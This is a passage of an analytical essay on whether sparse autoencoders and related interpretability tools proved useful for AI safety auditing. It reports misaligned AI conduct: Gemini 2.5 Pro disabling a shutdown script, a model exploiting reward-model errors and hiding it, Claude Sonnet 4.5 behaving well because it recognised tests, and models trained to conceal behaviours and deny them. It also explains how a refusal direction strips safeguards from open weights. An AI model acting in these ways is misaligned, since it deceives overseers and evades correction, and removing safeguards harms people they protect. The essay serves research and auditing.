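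Another participant, who wrote for both journals and forums, found that peer review demanded clearer thinking. Without it, the participant argued, people could easily believe they were making progress on work that a reviewer would quickly have shown to be half-finished or already done. The complaints from NLP researchers support this argument, because missing citations are among the easiest faults for an expert reviewer to catch. But the paper has to reach such an expert, and a reviewer who knows mostly about image models may never have heard of the earlier work.

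Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research objected to how long conferences take, telling Transformer that even the fastest need about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. But authors can post a preprint on the day they submit, and Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organisation FAR.AI, said that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it starts. Workshops are also faster than conferences, and in 2024 the mechanistic interpretability workshop sent out its decisions 25 days after the deadline. Delay matters most to newcomers whose next grant or job depends on an acceptance, and many MATS fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety.

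The worry that conferences distort researchers' choice of topic is harder to answer. A researcher with a new probe and a table of results can turn them into a conference paper in a few weeks. Someone who has spent a year learning why a theoretical problem is hard, like Wentworth's Alice, may have nothing that fits the format. If funders had made conference papers a condition of support, as Krueger's suggestion might lead them to do, they would probably have moved more people from theory into experiments, including interpretability. Funders could get much of the benefit of peer review, with less effect on choice of topic, by paying two outside experts, one of them from NLP, to write public reviews of a grantee's work in whatever form it appeared.

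## Did the rewarded work prove useful for safety?

Conference reviewers could not tell whether a new sparse autoencoder (SAE) would help catch a dangerous model, but researchers have since run experiments that bear on the question. SAEs are the best method to examine because every channel backed them. Anthropic and Google DeepMind trained large ones, MATS fellows and conference authors wrote papers about them, and small grants paid for software that newcomers used. Open Philanthropy called them a breakthrough in 2025, but also asked applicants for alternatives.

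### The wave after October 2023

In October 2023, Anthropic researchers published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which described the features they found by training SAEs on a very small language model. Some were easy to recognise, such as those for DNA sequences and legal language. Another group had posted similar results a few weeks earlier. Researchers then scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and openly released models (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*). Google DeepMind's SAEs for its Gemma 2 models took 20 petabytes of storage and about as much computing as GPT-3, according to Wiblin's summary of his interview with Nanda.

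*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists more than a dozen follow-up papers on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Some made SAEs more accurate or more efficient to train. Others looked for flaws, studied how features are arranged, or released benchmarks and collections of trained SAEs. ML Anthology lists nine works by Nanda from 2024 and 2025 with "sparse autoencoders" in the title, six of which appeared at a main conference.

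### A better score without a better tool

Many of the follow-up papers competed to lower the reconstruction error at a given sparsity. An activation is a list of *n* numbers, **x**. An SAE has a dictionary of *m* directions, **d**₁ to **d**ₘ, where *m* is often at least 32 times larger than *n*. For each activation, the SAE computes a strength *z* for every direction, with nearly all the strengths at zero, and adds up the rest:

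**x̂** = *z*₁**d**₁ + *z*₂**d**₂ + … + *z*ₘ**d**ₘ

Each direction is a feature. Researchers train the SAE to keep the rebuilt activation **x̂** close to the original **x** while using few features, typically by minimising ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ‖**z**‖₁. The first term is the squared error and the second is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by λ, so a larger λ pushes the SAE to use fewer features. To compare two designs, researchers fix the average number of active features, perhaps at 80, and see which has the smaller error. They often convert the error to explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation.

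Nobody has a list of the features a language model uses, so researchers can't check whether an SAE has found the right ones. The reconstruction score is a convenient substitute because anyone can compute it, report it and try to improve on it.

Greater sparsity can even make a dictionary worse. If an SAE had one feature for words that start with E and another for elephants, it would need both to represent "elephant". It can use only one if it builds the initial letter into the elephant feature and leaves the E feature off for that word. The E feature then means "starts with E but isn't the word elephant", an example from Wiblin's summary. If the same thing happened to a feature for lies, an auditor who relied on it could miss a whole category of lie.

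Korznikov and colleagues tested the variance-explained score on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. They compared each SAE feature with the true ones by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. In the simplest version, where every feature was equally common, three of four leading SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance, yet one of the three matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, which always keeps a fixed number of features active, found nearly all of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but the fourth found 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, mostly the most common ones. Missing a rare feature adds little to the average error, even though the features that matter most for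 safety may well be rare.

Korznikov and colleagues then compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had random directions or random activation patterns, using activations from real language models. The partly random versions scored nearly as well:

| Measure | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well automatic descriptions fit the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
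| Detecting a concept with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

One of these versions was less random than it sounds, because each direction could move during training as long as its similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. Such a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to almost any target (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), so this version could learn a good deal. The comparison shows that the usual measures aren't enough to establish that an SAE's features are real, but it doesn't show that trained SAEs learn nothing.

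### Tests on practical tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs on classification, which other methods already did. They collected 113 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each task, they trained an SAE probe, a classifier that used only the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between examples with each answer. They compared it with five standard methods, including logistic regression, trained on the model's raw activations.

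The test measured whether adding SAE probes would help someone who already had the five standard methods. For each task, the researchers picked whichever method did best on one set of examples and scored it on another. With plenty of clean data, they picked the SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on poor data, where they should have had an advantage because a classifier limited to meaningful features has less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. The training sets had as few as two examples, very uneven groups, or up to half their labels flipped. The researchers also changed the test examples, for instance by translating them into another language. SAE probes gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions. Newer SAE designs had better reconstruction scores but brought no statistically significant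 improvement.

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels wrote that they had wanted SAEs to outperform other methods. Several early successes disappeared when they built stronger baselines. SAE probes did better on 19.6% of tasks when they could use a whole text and the baselines could use only its last token. This fell to 8.7% when a baseline could also use the whole text.

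One reader objected that even a perfect SAE might fail this test. The researchers used the same layer of the model for every task, and the model may represent some concepts more clearly in another layer. A complicated concept might also consist of hundreds of simple features, too many for a probe limited to 128. This reasonable objection matters most to people who want to use SAEs to trace circuits or discover things nobody thought to look for, but it doesn't support the hope that SAEs would improve on ordinary probes.

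At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested SAEs on a task closer to safety, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Some requests contained jailbreaks, wording meant to bypass a model's safeguards. Others looked dangerous but were harmless, such as a request to count the words in a harmful instruction. The researchers trained detectors on some of these types of request and tested them on others. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect even on the new types. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. About 20 features together fitted them but did distinctly worse on the new types. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

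SAEs helped Smith and colleagues notice that their harmful and harmless examples had different formatting, which a probe could have exploited. They thought they could have found this without SAEs, given more time. They concluded that the field had probably overinvested in SAEs, though they still wanted to use them to investigate puzzling behaviour. The probe that outperformed the SAEs also reads a model's internals, so the result counts against SAEs more than against looking inside models. But a probe used only as an alarm doesn't explain how the model works.

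### Why Google DeepMind turned to proxy tasks

By late 2025, the Google DeepMind team blamed its slow progress partly on the score it used, reconstruction error. Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that they had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping to describe any activation in terms people could understand. In the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, they learned little about whether this was possible. They could lower the error, but they didn't know how low it had to be or what lowering it would let anyone do.

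Nanda and colleagues decided to measure progress with proxy tasks, which researchers can test on today's models and which stand in for safety goals they can't test yet. For example, finding an aim that other researchers have deliberately trained into a current model could stand in for finding hidden aims in future AI systems. Success on a proxy task has to be good evidence of progress towards the real goal. Nanda and colleagues warned that a lie detector could pass a test by catching only models that write "I should lie now", and then miss strategic deception.

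They also recommended trying the simplest method first. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. They had planned to use interpretability tools if simpler methods failed, but never needed to.

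The team tries to learn within two weeks whether a new research direction is working. Like Nanda's two-week sprints at MATS, this could favour problems that give quick results. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic succeeds with a looser approach, in which researchers follow their curiosity and use an objective task mainly as a final check. In one MATS project with Lindsey, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is, then found a direction in the activations that might make models harder to jailbreak. Nanda and colleagues thought such freedom suited people with excellent judgement and early access to new models, which few newcomers have.

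### Where sparse autoencoders helped

The best-known success for SAEs came from an auditing game at Anthropic in 2025. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that the system gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Three of the four teams that audited the model discovered the hidden objective, and according to Wiblin's summary, teams that used SAEs won.

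Later work on the same model made the success less impressive. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report that automated auditors had previously succeeded with an SAE trained on the data that gave the model its objective. They failed with an SAE trained on other data. The first SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a way to search the training data for incriminating documents. That could still help a company that has the data, but it would be a smaller achievement than reading the model's objective from its activations.

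SAEs have a better record at finding things nobody was looking for. In a MATS project on why models invent facts, Javier Ferrando and Oscar Obeso came across features that indicated whether a model could recall facts about a named person or thing. Artificially activating these features made the model invent answers or respond that it did not know simple facts. Nanda and colleagues valued this mainly as evidence that SAEs can uncover unexpected structure. They thought researchers who already know what they are looking for usually do better to build a dataset for it.

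### Claude Sonnet 4.5

In 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests suddenly dropped to 0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Nanda and colleagues, this happened because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which also tested the model, couldn't rule out that recognising tests partly explained its low rates of deception.

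Lindsey's team built a steering vector from a pair of contrasting prompts. *Tim Hua's Shortform* gives the example of telling the model that a scenario is fictional or real. When the team used the vector to suppress the model's awareness of being tested, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. Without this test, a company could have released the model believing that the misaligned behaviour had disappeared.

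SAEs contributed to this investigation too, by helping with the diagnosis. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features for "fake or suspicious content" grew stronger during training, which suggested that the model was learning to recognise artificial situations. The researchers also steered with SAE features, but Nanda and colleagues report that the vector from a single pair of prompts, which takes far fewer resources to produce, worked best.

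The 8% figure is uncertain because steering can itself cause strange behaviour. Some vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't make it misbehave more. Choosing whichever vector produced the most misbehaviour would overstate the problem. Nanda and colleagues thought they should judge a vector by how well it suppresses awareness of testing, and look at misbehaviour only afterwards. Hua's MATS project offered a cleaner check because his team trained models to act differently in tests and so knew what the steering should reveal.

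Anthropic used the same kind of steering when it audited Claude Opus 4.6. Models' awareness of testing remains a concern, since Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models. So far, the company has seen this awareness have only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

### Two papers that were publishable and useful

The steering vectors in these audits are closely related to contrastive activation addition, a method that Nina Panickssery developed with colleagues as a MATS fellow. It averages over many pairs of examples, one showing a behaviour such as flattery and the other its opposite. The paper appeared at ACL 2024, and auditors have built tools on the method. Some of the credit belongs to Alexander Turner and colleagues, who had already steered models with contrasting prompts. The best vector for Sonnet 4.5 came from a single pair,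 which is closer to Turner's method than to Panickssery's.

Andy Arditi worked on the other paper in Nanda's MATS stream, and Panickssery was one of his co-authors. They made a similar vector from a chat model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Removing the vector's direction from the model's activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, while adding the vector made it refuse harmless ones. ML Anthology lists the paper at an ICML workshop and then at NeurIPS in 2024.

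Nanda and colleagues cite this refusal direction as a good example of an explanation that yields a testable prediction. Anyone with a model's weights can also use the direction to remove the model's safeguards with little compute. People deciding whether to release weights need to know this, though attackers can use it too. A later MATS project applied a similar idea during training, removing directions for unwanted concepts so that the model didn't learn to rely on them.

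Both papers count against the claim that publishable work necessarily crowds out useful work. Their results were easy to show, because a reader can see in minutes that steering changes a model's answers, and reviewers rewarded them without having to judge their value for safety. Other researchers still found them useful. The papers are weaker evidence about typical work, because they stand out for being successful. Nanda has supervised more than 30 MATS papers, and nobody has published a count of how many were later used in an audit or safeguard. Publishability would look like a fairly good guide to usefulness if 15 of them had been useful, but a poor one if only these two had.

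The system also rewarded at least one negative study of SAEs. Kantamneni and Engels did the study in Nanda's MATS stream, and ICML published it. Kantamneni later joined Anthropic, and Engels joined Google DeepMind. One case can't show how companies treat disappointing results in general, but it suggests that the system doesn't reward only attractive demonstrations.

### Can internal methods audit real models?

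Tests in 2026 gave mixed results for newer tools as well as for SAEs. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator questioned each model and could then make ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. Some extra tools helped, while others made it worse:

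| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A second AI model writes texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| The target writes users' messages, with a second AI model's help | 53.2% |
| A second AI model supplies the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| A steering vector meant to make the target honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use a model's internals. SAEs provided little benefit overall, although they raised the rate of detecting one model's hidden opposition to AI regulation from 1 in 16 runs to 8 in 16. Two of the best tools in the table detected it in 15 of 16. Honesty steering did badly because it produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. A technique that worked on Sonnet 4.5 can therefore mislead auditors when used for a different purpose.

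The investigator may have been part of the problem. SAEs revealed features about programming competitions in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might use such clues better.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had more success with natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in ordinary English. One copy of the model writes the description, a second tries to rebuild the activation from it, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. During the audit of Opus 4.6, an early version sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user was a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

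The researchers also returned to the model that tended to add chocolate to recipes. Automated auditors equipped with the new tool could find its hidden objective without seeing any training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help. But when the auditors could search the documents from the first stage of training, ordinary search worked well and the new tool added nothing. Anthropic was testing its own tool, and the researchers had changed the scoring rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which they thought the old rules had undervalued. They settled the new rules before scoring the full set of runs.

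*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes that models make naturally, rather than implanted behaviour. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 described a programming function incorrectly in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed two of the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30. They collected many such cases and asked an AI system to predict whether a proposed change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. The system's predictions were no better with SAEs, or with either of two newer tools (one of them the natural language autoencoder), than from reading the conversation alone.

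Karvonen and colleagues thought that auditing games make these tools look more useful than they are. A model trained to keep a secret word will have that word active internally even when nothing in the conversation mentions it, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. When a mistake arises naturally, however, the cause is already in the prompt, and the auditor has to work out which part of the prompt led to it. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions almost never contained causal claims.

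Karvonen and colleagues also examined four published cases in which the natural language autoencoder had produced a possible explanation, including the Russian replies. In each case, another AI model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This weakens the evidence for the tool, though an auditor with only a list of plausible guesses wouldn't know which to investigate first. The study also tested only tools that read activations, so its result doesn't cover steering. Three of its authors, Kantamneni, Ong and Marks, had also helped write the paper that introduced the autoencoder, so they were publishing evidence against their own tool.

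Natural language autoencoders may repeat the SAEs' problem with scores, because their training also rewards accurate reconstruction. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that this training doesn't penalise a false statement if the second model can still rebuild the activation. Researchers have noticed the problem sooner than they did with SAEs. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, judged the tool by auditing tasks, such as detecting when a hint had misled a model. Every score improved early in training, but longer training could worsen some auditing scores.

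### The case for ambitious reverse-engineering

The weakness that Karvonen and colleagues found is also an argument for more ambitious work. If activations show which concepts are present but not what causes what, researchers may have to find the causes by reverse-engineering the model, which means tracing its circuits or studying its weights. Reverse-engineering could also help with models that don't write out their reasoning, where the simple method that explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown would fail.

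Kantamneni and Engels thought it reasonable to keep working on an ambitious version of SAEs, since many scientific advances took years to produce results. But they wanted people to separate that hope from a belief that current SAEs work well. Nanda and colleagues also called ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several and did not want everyone to stop working on it. They doubted that the next researcher to join the field should work on it, because SAEs still make large errors and models can compensate when someone disables a component, which hides what the component did.

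The two sides disagree most about how to judge the work before it succeeds. Nanda and colleagues would test even ambitious projects on practical tasks. A supporter of such projects could answer that a partial explanation of a circuit may have no practical use, so early tests would end projects that needed ten years. The history of SAEs makes this defence harder to accept unconditionally, because the papers reported steady progress on the wrong measure. Researchers could instead state in advance what a partial explanation should predict, as Arditi and his co-authors did for refusal. That would test whether the explanation is true without requiring it to be useful yet.

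### What the same people would otherwise have done

These tests can show how useful a tool is, but not whether its developers should have worked on something else. Nobody can observe what the people who spent 2024 on SAEs would have done without the grants, mentors and jobs that supported the topic. They might have built better probes for deception, or followed another trend that produced less. Some might have left AI safety.

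It is hard to estimate how much effort the detour into sparse autoencoders (SAEs) wasted, because researchers needed good SAEs to find out that they were disappointing. Kantamneni and colleagues relied on the collection that Google DeepMind had released at great expense in mid-2024, and published their negative results about half a year later. Outsiders could hardly have run that test much earlier, but Google DeepMind's own team could have. That team believes that using proxy tasks would have made its progress much faster.
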